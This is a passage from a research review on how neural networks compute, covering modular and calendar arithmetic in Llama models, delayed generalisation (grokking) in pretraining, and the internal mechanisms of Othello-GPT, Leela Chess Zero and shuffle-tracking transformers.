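| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circles, Engels and colleagues moved the vector for the day in the question to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. After the Clock work, the natural interpretation was that the models answer by rotating around the circle.

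Two of their other results should have raised doubts about this. GPT-2 also has the circles but did no better than chance. Llama and Mistral could work out that two days from Monday is Wednesday, but they did no better than chance when the team wrote the same kind of problem as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

The intervention also can't show how a model adds. Any method for finding the day after Monday has to start by identifying Monday. If the model keeps that information on a circle, changing the position on it will change the answer, even if later layers only read off "day 1" and never rotate anything. The circle may be a by-product of text in which neighbouring days appear in similar contexts.

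### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions by adding with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, rather than by rotating around the circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February.

The model's accuracy already suggests this. Feucht and colleagues asked about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, adding up to two full cycles:

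| Task | Adding up to one cycle | Adding up to two cycles | Answer doesn't wrap around | Answer wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns split up the questions that add up to two cycles. The model has trouble only when the answer passes the end of the year. If it added by rotating around a circle, three months after November should be as easy as three months after June, because both are the same rotation. It scored 97% on ordinary sums of numbers up to 100.

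To find where the model combines its inputs, the team searched for small sets of directions in the running vector that each carry one piece of information. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time for both the starting month and the number of months. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the final answer began to work. The team searched separately for each task, including ordinary addition, and found that the model combines its inputs in the same layer every time.

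Other evidence points to the same part of the network. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on a closely related model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and found that the sum becomes much easier to read from around layer 16 and is almost perfectly readable from layer 19. Feucht and colleagues could find the circles throughout the network at the position of the original month or weekday, but at the last position, where the addition takes place, the circles didn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, when the model already has the sum.

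The strongest evidence comes from copying activations between different tasks. When the team copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. This worked at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks, and for months it worked about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. The team also copied activations the other way, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14. Across all the month questions, over 60% of these transfers gave the expected number, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and none produced a month.

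The transfers also distinguish 3 from 15, though both mean March. A circle with a period of 12 puts both at the same point, so the model can't be relying on one at this stage. For questions about months that the model answered incorrectly, such as the one about twenty months after October, 63% of the transfers still produced the right sum (30 in this example). For many of these questions, the model adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum to a month.

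### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked at how layer 18 represents the sum. Probes trained only on ordinary addition could reliably read waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than cycles of 7, 12 or 24. The team then used the same probes to change the model's answers to the cyclic questions. For "four months after March", they set the waves to the values for 6 instead of 7, and the model's answers shifted from July towards June. They had to make the new waves ten times as strong as the originals to get this effect, which they take as a sign that later layers may also depend on something else.

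A small group of neurons produces most of these waves. The team looked for neurons in layer 18 that write mainly to the directions that carry the sum, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 also include almost all the neurons the same search found for months, weekdays and hours.

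In this model, each neuron multiplies two signals:

*activation = σ(g · h) × (u · h)*

Here *h* is the running vector, *g* and *u* are the neuron's input weights, and σ is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. Such a neuron can directly multiply information about the two numbers, which is the hard step of the Clock algorithm. On the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take in one number through *g* and the other through *u*. In one of them, the first factor responds to hours that are multiples of 5, and the second responds to added numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

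Each neuron is active at one of the six periods and writes to the circle with the same period. The outputs of all the neurons with a given period add up to a point on that circle. For four hours after 18:00, these points are at about the correct angles for 22, which are 144° at period 5, 72° at period 10 and 36° at period 20. At period 2, one neuron favours odd sums and another favours even ones. When the team removed just these two neurons, some of the probability moved to the numbers on either side of the correct answer.

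This is much closer to the Clock than anything researchers had traced in a language model before. The neurons work with waves at several periods, many of them multiply information about the two numbers, and their outputs add up to the angle of the sum. But the team hasn't derived a formula that predicts each neuron's contribution, like the one Yip and colleagues derived for the Pizza algorithm.

The conversion from 14 to February remains unexplained, and it looks less like an algorithm. A model with a general method for taking remainders should be able to use it when asked for a remainder. Feucht and colleagues asked the model 1,000 questions of the form "What is (*a* + *b*) mod *k*?", and it did badly for most values of *k*. These included 7, 12 and 24, where it did worse than on the equivalent questions about weekdays, months and hours, even when the sums were in the same range. Its accuracy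 on months also falls as the sum grows, from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. A set of learned associations, such as "14 goes with February", would produce this pattern, because text rarely requires knowing what month 30 is.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, give another reason not to read too much into the circles. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the vector for Monday slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues saw similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but these were at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than a minute and a half, while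 an equally large move away from the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

By itself, that finding doesn't rule out rotation. The Clock networks also have a fixed set of points on each circle, and adding whole numbers only moves between those points. The transfers between tasks are much better evidence against rotation.

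### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The studies overlap in which models they cover, but they don't establish the same things about each one:

| Model | Causal evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, trained further on addition | Removing long or short waves causes the predicted errors | How it combines the waves of two numbers |
| GPT-J | A helix can stand in for a number, and fitted waves for neurons' inputs | How two helices become one |
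| Mistral 7B | The weekday circle carries the day in the question | How it adds |
| Llama3-8B | Removing the neurons that match a rule does most harm where the rule applies; swapping groups of neurons changes single digits | How neurons detect properties of the sum |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sums transfer between tasks; 28 neurons in one layer do most of that layer's work on addition | An exact formula for those neurons, and the conversion to months |

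Nikankin and colleagues found their heuristics in Llama3-8B, and Feucht and colleagues found their shared mechanism in its successor, which has the same architecture. The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. For example, a neuron that is active for even sums follows a remainder rule and also has a period of 2. For sums below 100, a neuron with a period of 100 is active over a single range, like a neuron for results between 40 and 70. If Nikankin and colleagues' program were run on the 28 neurons, it would probably match many of them to at least one rule.

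The heuristic account explains little about how a neuron can detect the last digit of a result that the model hasn't computed yet. The wave account explains this for layer 18, where neurons multiply signals from the two numbers. It also explains how so few neurons can be enough. There are 100 possible pairs of last digits, so 28 neurons can't have a separate rule for each pair. They have to work together, each contributing part of the answer on many different sums.

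In GPT-J, a wave formula works as a substitute for the numbers being added, even numbers that weren't used to fit it. There would be no reason for this if the neurons were independent rules that respond to particular numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, later layers can use a sum from ordinary addition to produce a month, a weekday or an hour. Such wide reuse is hard to explain with rules specific to one type of question. The addition of small numbers therefore seems better described as a compact procedure carried out by rule-like neurons than as a collection of unrelated heuristics.

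The heuristic account remains stronger for arithmetic other than addition. Nikankin and colleagues covered subtraction, multiplication and division, while nearly all the causal evidence for waves concerns addition, and the helix explains multiplication less fully. GPT-J also appears to represent numbers above 99 differently from smaller ones. Even for addition, Feucht and colleagues traced only one layer in detail, and they had to amplify its waves to ten times their normal strength to control the answer.

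All of these models are also small or old by current standards. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 3.1 from July 2024, though both 2026 studies still used the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The largest open model in the causal experiments has 70 billion weights, and swapping digits worked least well in that model. Yan also ran probes on Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, but probes can't show what a model uses. The experiments on sums also made the models answer immediately, whereas many newer models write out their working first, which lets them add one column at a time.

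## Whether delayed generalisation happens outside small tasks

Even if language models add small numbers with a compact procedure, they may not have learned it the way the small networks did. When Nanda and colleagues' network grokked modular addition, its held-out accuracy improved long after its training accuracy (a delay), the improvement was steep once it began (a jump), and a trigonometric procedure replaced memorised answers (a replacement). Researchers call all three "grokking", but they don't always occur together. For example, Yildirim's modified transformers learned modular addition with no delay.

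### How large-scale training differs

Nanda and colleagues' network saw each training pair about 10,000 times before it generalised. Charton and Kempe (2024) note in *Emergent properties with repeated examples* that the first GPT saw each example 100 times on average and GPT-2 20 times, while recent language models see most of their text only once. When a model sees each text only once, its loss on a new batch measures how well it predicts text it hasn't trained on, so it is hard to identify a period in which the model has fitted its data but not yet generalised.

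Large models are also trained on far more data than they can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that they can store about 3.6 bits per weight (*How much do language models memorize?*). At that rate, the division network of Power and colleagues could store 1.4 million bits, nearly 50 times what its 4,656 training answers require. A model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text could store only about 0.002 bits per token.

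Morris and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when the data exceed a model's capacity, because the model then stores less about individual texts and more about general patterns. But they compared models trained on data sets of different sizes, so they aren't describing a delay during training.

Modular addition is a single skill with a limited number of possible questions. A language model learns a huge number of skills at once, and nobody can list all the sentences it might have to continue, so researchers can't say what share of them it has seen. They also usually test the model on tasks that look quite different from predicting the next token.

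### Two-step reasoning after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a long delay before generalisation on a task somewhat closer to what language models do. They generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them, along with many conclusions that combine two facts. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

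The model got over 99% of its training examples right after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on unseen conclusions had not risen above 9.2% by then. That accuracy came close to 100% after about 50 times as much training. The model also learned to compare two entities, such as deciding which of two people is younger, and again generalised only after very long training.

The model could correctly compare facts it had seen only by themselves, never as part of a conclusion, but it couldn't combine them, even after two million steps. Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find out why. To combine facts, the early layers find Michelle and the later layers look up when she was born. The later layers need their own copy of the second fact, and training doesn't push them to store one if no conclusion uses it. For comparisons, the early layers look up both facts in parallel, so one copy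 is enough.

This is good evidence that the model replaced one method with another, as well as generalising late. When the model had just fitted its training data, the intermediate answer (Michelle, in the example) had very little influence on the final one, which suggests that the model was mostly recalling whole conclusions. That influence grew substantially as the model generalised. The two-step method also requires storing at most two copies of the 40,000 facts, while memorising everything in this run means storing about 314,000 facts and conclusions.

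Models generalise sooner when the training data contain more conclusions per fact. When Wang and colleagues raised this ratio from 7.2 to 18, the model correctly inferred 96.7% of unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio didn't shorten the delay. The delay here seems to depend on how often the training data use the rule rather than on how much data there is.

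He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, showed that the delay and the mechanism can come apart. Their transformer uses the same weights in successive layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of each fact. They tested it on conclusions from facts that it had seen only by themselves. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps and took about a million to generalise. They then changed the training data in two ways:

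- **Questions that used each of these facts in both positions.** The model reached the same two-step solution within 300,000 steps.
- **Questions that used them only as the second fact.** Accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the correct intermediate answer no longer appeared in the middle layers.

They looked for the intermediate answer by converting the middle layers' activations directly into scores for entities, a method that could miss an answer stored in another form. A further experiment makes this less of a concern. When they taught the models new facts, the model with no visible intermediate answer memorised them but couldn't combine them with old ones. Even the models with the two-step solution could use a new fact only in the first step, so their procedure was less general than perfect test accuracy suggested.

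He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking adds memorised facts to a reasoning path the model already has. This doesn't contradict the evidence for a replacement, because Wang and colleagues saw the replacement on conclusions from ordinary facts, where the model still has to develop that path.

### Repeated examples

Repetition gives a network the chance to memorise, so one might expect a model to learn general rules more easily if it never sees the same example twice. Charton and Kempe found the opposite on three mathematical tasks. In one of them, transformers with 35 million weights had to multiply two numbers of up to a million modulo 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples in total, but the number of different examples varied:

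| Different examples | Average times the model saw each one | Average accuracy | Models that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Practically unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

Repeating only some of the examples worked even better. 15 of 26 models reached 99% accuracy when they saw 2.5 million random examples about 60 times each, mixed with 450 million new ones. Choosing the repeated examples carefully made little difference in a similar experiment on greatest common divisors.

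The models learned multiplication in sudden steps, often with a plateau at 51% accuracy before a final jump to 99%. A model would score 51% if it recognised when the answer was 0 and narrowed every other answer to two candidates, so the plateau may reflect a partial rule. If so, these models had a useful intermediate solution, a stage that explanations of grokking usually leave out.

Charton and Kempe report no delay like the one in grokking, and weight decay had no clear benefit when they tried it on greatest common divisors. They didn't examine the networks' internal computations, so the jumps in their results can't show whether a procedure replaced memorised answers. One reason repetition might help is that it can speed up the development of attention to just a few relevant tokens, according to *The emergence of sparse attention*, a presentation by Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues.

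Charton and Kempe believe that the same effect already occurs in language models, because text from the internet is full of quotations, copied passages and duplicated code, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a single pass through the training data is more like the small experiments than it sounds.

### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Pretraining is the main stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked how well a model with 162 million weights could copy from earlier in its input during pretraining on 40 billion tokens. They showed the model 50 strings of random tokens, repeated the beginning of one, and checked whether it completed the string correctly. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and rose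 sharply at 15 billion.

This is a clear jump, but the delay is harder to interpret. A flat training loss means the model had stopped improving quickly on text in general, but it could still have been bad at copying within its training text. Lv and colleagues reply that a standard measure of how much the model benefits from earlier text had already stabilised at about 1.85 billion tokens. But a model can benefit from earlier text in many ways that don't involve reproducing a meaningless string exactly. Copying also didn't replace memorised answers, because the model had never seen the random strings it was tested on. Copying is a compact procedure that works for any tokens, so the experiment shows that a language model can acquire such a procedure quite suddenly.

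In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a more general pattern in ten copies of OLMoE saved during its pretraining. OLMoE has seven billion weights and sends each input through a selection of subnetworks called experts. The researchers counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low, and they measured generalisation with benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

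Li and colleagues found no moment at which the model had memorised most of its data and then improved on most of the tests. They therefore grouped the training texts by when the model memorised them, grouped the test questions by when it began to answer them consistently, and paired groups with similar content. In the mathematics pairs they present, accuracy rose only after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking.

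This method partly produces the jumps, because grouping questions by when the model starts to get them right guarantees that each group improves at about that time. The loss on a text may also be low because the text is easy to predict, not because the model has memorised it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can level off before the model has seen the text.

Their evidence on whether general procedures replaced separately stored answers is more interesting but indirect. After the loss levelled off, the model sent similar texts through increasingly similar sequences of experts. The difference between these sequences correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, depending on the subject, although each correlation is based on at most ten saved copies of the model. One would expect more sharing of experts if such a replacement were happening, but the shared experts could just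 as well contain widely used heuristics.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each copy before testing it, so the effects may not come from pretraining alone. They also wanted a split closer to the usual one between training and held-out examples. They therefore tested grammar with pairs of sentences like "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", and separated the pairs by whether the critical phrase, in either form, had appeared word for word in the training text.

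Models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights were trained on about 200 million tokens of web text. On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-weight model took 100 to 900 more steps to reach 80% accuracy on phrases it had not seen than on phrases it had. The training loss fell smoothly throughout. Random splits of the same size rarely produced such long lags.

This is the most direct evidence of a delay in ordinary language modelling, though the delay is short and the five patterns are not a random sample. Muckatira and colleagues started with 67 patterns, removed those that were too easy, too hard or unsuitable for their method, then removed one more because it showed no lag. The phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier even if the model hasn't memorised them. A model that has never seen "this sketch" may also have seen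 thousands of other phrases that follow the same rule.

The study doesn't establish that one mechanism replaced another. Some attention heads focused more on the words that determine the correct form, as a grammatical rule would require. But the model's representation of the difference between correct and incorrect sentences spread over more directions as it generalised, which is not an obvious sign of a more compact solution. Nikankin and colleagues had similarly found no switch in Pythia from another mechanism to arithmetic heuristics.

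### Scarce data or hidden transitions

One objection is that grokking results from scarce data and strong weight decay, so it has little relevance to large models. Considerable evidence supports the part about data. Power and colleagues saw the longest delays with barely enough examples, and Wang and colleagues removed the delay by raising the ratio of conclusions to facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of model sizes that consistently grok shrinks as the modulus increases. With a modulus of 193, 197 or 199, no model size tested showed a delay in all ten of its runs, even though the full table for each modulus has fewer than 40,000 entries.

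The part about weight decay is weaker, since networks have grokked without it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds the same in a model simple enough to study mathematically. In that model, the delay depends on the initial weights, the strength of the pattern in the data, and the number of examples relative to the number of input dimensions. Data can be scarce in this sense even in a corpus of trillions of tokens, because the corpus may contain very few examples of a particular skill.

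The main reply to the objection is that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills at random times over 100,000 steps, and each skill takes 100 steps to learn and lowers the average loss by 0.001. On average, the model is learning one skill at any time, so the overall loss declines almost steadily even though each skill appears suddenly.

There is some evidence that delayed generalisation happens outside small tasks. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model whose accuracy on phrases changed abruptly while its overall validation loss fell smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) searched for such changes without choosing the skills in advance. They split each change in a token's loss into contributions from the weights moving in different directions, then grouped tokens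 whose contributions changed at similar times.

They tried this on a nine-million-weight transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. In one of the groups, 97% of the digits required carrying. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves instead, no group exceeded 51%. About 36% of the groups found with their method had a sudden change after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. They found similar changes for grammatical constructions in a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia.

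These results mean that a smooth curve doesn't establish gradual learning, at least in small models. But many of the changes are sudden only in one component of the loss, and the total loss on the same tokens can remain smooth. A model can also learn a skill suddenly without memorising anything first, so these jumps alone don't show delayed generalisation. To show the kind of replacement that occurs in modular addition, researchers would have to intervene on the mechanism behind one skill at several points in pretraining and find that correct answers depend first on stored examples and later on a procedure, which none of these pretraining studies did.

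## Whether the pattern holds outside arithmetic

Arithmetic may favour compact procedures more than most tasks do, because one formula can cover every sum. Researchers have also looked inside networks that play Othello, solve chess puzzles or track shuffled objects. An exact procedure exists for each of these tasks, but the obvious one takes many steps in sequence, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The network therefore has to learn either an exact method with fewer sequential steps or an approximate one.

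### Othello: a board built from local rules

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, with no description of the board. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the current colour of each disc, because a disc can change colour many times. Probes could still recover the state of each square from the network's activations, and editing the activations to represent a different board state could change the moves it predicted.

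Those probes were nonlinear, so they might have done part of the calculation themselves. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. In 2023, Nanda and two co-authors raised the accuracy of linear probes above 99% by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move (recounted in Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*).

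*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared linear probes for both kinds of label with a baseline that uses the moves but ignores colour changes. With black and white labels, the baseline gets about 76% of squares right and the probe gets 75%, so the probe provides no evidence that the network works out colour changes. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the baseline gets 80% and the probe gets 99%, which is strong evidence that it does.

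The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network encoded the board, but only deeper networks used that encoding to predict moves.

None of this explains how Othello-GPT computes the board. A person would update the board after every move, which takes up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move. When it processes move 30, the finished board from move 29 exists only in the later layers at move 29, and the early layers at move 30 don't have access to those layers.

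In 2024, a team that published interim results on LessWrong concluded that the network probably adds up many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule makes sense because a disc on A4 often traps discs along that row. But it depends only on whether the squares are occupied, so it also applies in positions where those discs don't change colour.

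Rules like this can still produce an accurate board if other rules correct their mistakes. Suppose B4 already belonged to the player who moved to A4, so nothing in the row changes. The first rule might add, say, 2 points to "theirs" for C4, and a later rule that checks the owner of B4 might subtract 3. A linear probe measures only the total. The team saw the network's estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as they would if many fallible rules contributed to them.

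The network must then work out the legal moves from the board. A move is legal if at least one line of discs allows it, and Othello has 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square. The team found 610 neurons that detect small groups of these patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in three of the middle layers covered about three quarters of all the patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. These are heuristics in the strict sense, relying on tendencies such as corners rarely being legal moves early in the game.

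Singh and colleagues automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, and checked how well it predicted the neuron's activation. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The team then chose one pattern for each square and removed the neurons that matched it. They compared positions where this pattern made the move legal with positions where another pattern did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the centre:

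| Effect on the move's probability | Chosen pattern | Another pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34% | 8% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons evidently do what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of detecting that the move is legal.

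The pattern neurons are harder to classify, because each pattern is enough to make a move legal and one short rule generates all 1,036 patterns. Checking every pattern would identify legal moves exactly, but Othello-GPT has gaps in its coverage. The term "heuristics" fits the rules for updating the board much better, because many of them are wrong in some positions.

Even there, the rules may not explain everything the network does. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also finds that the network's directions for different squares and colours share a common structure, which would be unexpected if the network used 64 unrelated sets of rules. The 2024 team couldn't rule out a compact algorithm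 alongside the rules.

Othello-GPT's top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 moves, whereas a simple program would never make an illegal move. If the network relies on local rules, its errors should cluster in unusual positions that those rules handle badly. The team proposed this check but hadn't run it.

### Chess: looking ahead without searching

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, normally combines the network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to compute where the pieces are. It treats each square as a token, so the team could examine what it computes at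 each square.

They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. They dropped the puzzles that Leela got wrong, and also those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough for those. About 22,500 remained. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should represent the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

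For each puzzle, the team made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They copied activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time, and measured the drop in the right move's log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential of 61 other squares lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

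One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting only that connection's attention weight to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way one type of piece moves. Preventing the rook heads from reading h4, for example, hides what a rook there would attack. This kind of edit lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe on the trained network predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

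A sceptic on LessWrong replied that Leela might instead have learned patterns that span several moves. A player who has seen many knight sacrifices on g6 can recognise when one will work without imagining the rook on h4. An algorithm should handle unfamiliar positions, while patterns would need many similar examples. To test this, the sceptic used Leela's second output, an estimate of who will win. If Leela finds a checkmate, this estimate should also give it a high chance of winning.

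The test used 1,895 composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half, but its average estimated chance of winning was only about 40% for the checkmates it solved, compared with 30% for those it missed. It also solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a player who calculates. When White had far fewer pieces, the estimate fell to almost zero even if Leela had chosen the winning move.

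A researcher from the original study replied that these problems are so hard that Leela probably often finds the first move by luck, which the study's own filtering was designed to prevent. The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. The researcher thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. The sceptic accepted that the results also fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

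Much of the remaining dispute is about search. Looking ahead means working out what happens along a line of play, while a general search also compares alternative lines and can continue until it finds an answer. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line per puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances, and reports evidence that it considers several lines. But the network's behaviour varied greatly between positions, and because it has a fixed 15 layers, it can't keep searching for as long as a position requires.

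*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) showed that Leela can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. The researchers applied the network's output weights to its middle layers to see which move it would choose at each one. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some earlier layer but not at the last. The tests that Jenner and colleagues used gave similar results on these "forgotten" puzzles and on solved ones. For example, a probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

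Most of the forgotten solutions begin with a check or a capture, and 87% involve a sacrifice. Leela usually played a quiet move instead. In its later layers, it increasingly favours moves that keep its own king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same edit, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela newly solved 519 and failed 129 that it had solved before.

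Training doesn't directly reward this caution on such puzzles. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of the search program, and when the team ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of the weight on average. The preference for safety is probably a heuristic that works in most games and that the network also applies in positions where it is wrong.

This weakens the simplest arguments on both sides. Finding look-ahead inside the network doesn't guarantee that it will determine the move, and a wrong move or a pessimistic estimate of who will win doesn't show that look-ahead is absent. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* leaves open whether Leela has a general form of look-ahead or many specialised patterns. The newer experiments don't fully resolve that question, but they do show that a look-ahead mechanism and a competing heuristic can operate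 on the same position.

### Following a shuffle

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a system has a finite number of states and each input moves it from one state to another. One such task is to track five cups through 100 rearrangements and give their final order. Simulating the rearrangements one at a time takes 100 steps, far more than the number of layers in most transformers. In the paper, a shortcut is a network that gives the same answers as the simulation with far fewer layers than steps. These shortcuts can be exact, although the word often refers to a misleading trick.

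The main idea is to combine shuffles before working out where any cup is. Four shuffles can be grouped in pairs:

*a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub>a<sub>4</sub> = (a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>)(a<sub>3</sub>a<sub>4</sub>)*

The first layer combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the second combines pairs into groups of four, and each later layer doubles the group size again, so seven layers are enough for 128 shuffles. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can do this for any such system, with the number of layers growing only logarithmically with the number of steps.

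Some tasks need even fewer layers. A one-layer network can work out whether a light is on after many presses of its switch by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. In general, the number of layers can stay fixed, however long the sequence, if the system breaks down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. Shuffling five objects doesn't break down this way, so a transformer of reasonable size can't handle arbitrarily long shuffles with a fixed number of layers unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

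Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every system, the best of 20 runs at some depth got more than 99% of held-out answers right. The networks had seen at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. But on the light-switch task, the networks made more mistakes when the number of presses was unusual. A network would make these errors if it counted the presses, which is a sound first step, but had learned separately for each total whether it was odd.

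These experiments show that models can learn shortcuts through training, but the team didn't work out in detail which ones. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside language models that they had trained on shuffles of three or five objects. They listed several procedures the models might use and worked out what activation patching and probes should show for each. For example, if a model combines shuffles in groups, the longest sequence whose answer a probe can read should roughly double in length with each layer.

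Most models matched one of two procedures. Some combined shuffles in progressively larger groups, as in the general shortcut. Others first worked out parity. Any shuffle can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and parity is whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. For example, a shuffle of three swaps followed by a shuffle of two makes five swaps, so the parity is odd. Parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. These models then used a grouping method to find the correct order among the other 60.

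The parity rule is a heuristic that always holds, and the models that used it kept it as the first step of a larger procedure. They learned parity first and the full answer later, and they usually did worse on longer sequences than models that only grouped shuffles. Li and colleagues suspect that the step after parity is brittle and may partly rely on memorisation. They also point out that matching the pattern expected of a procedure is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation.

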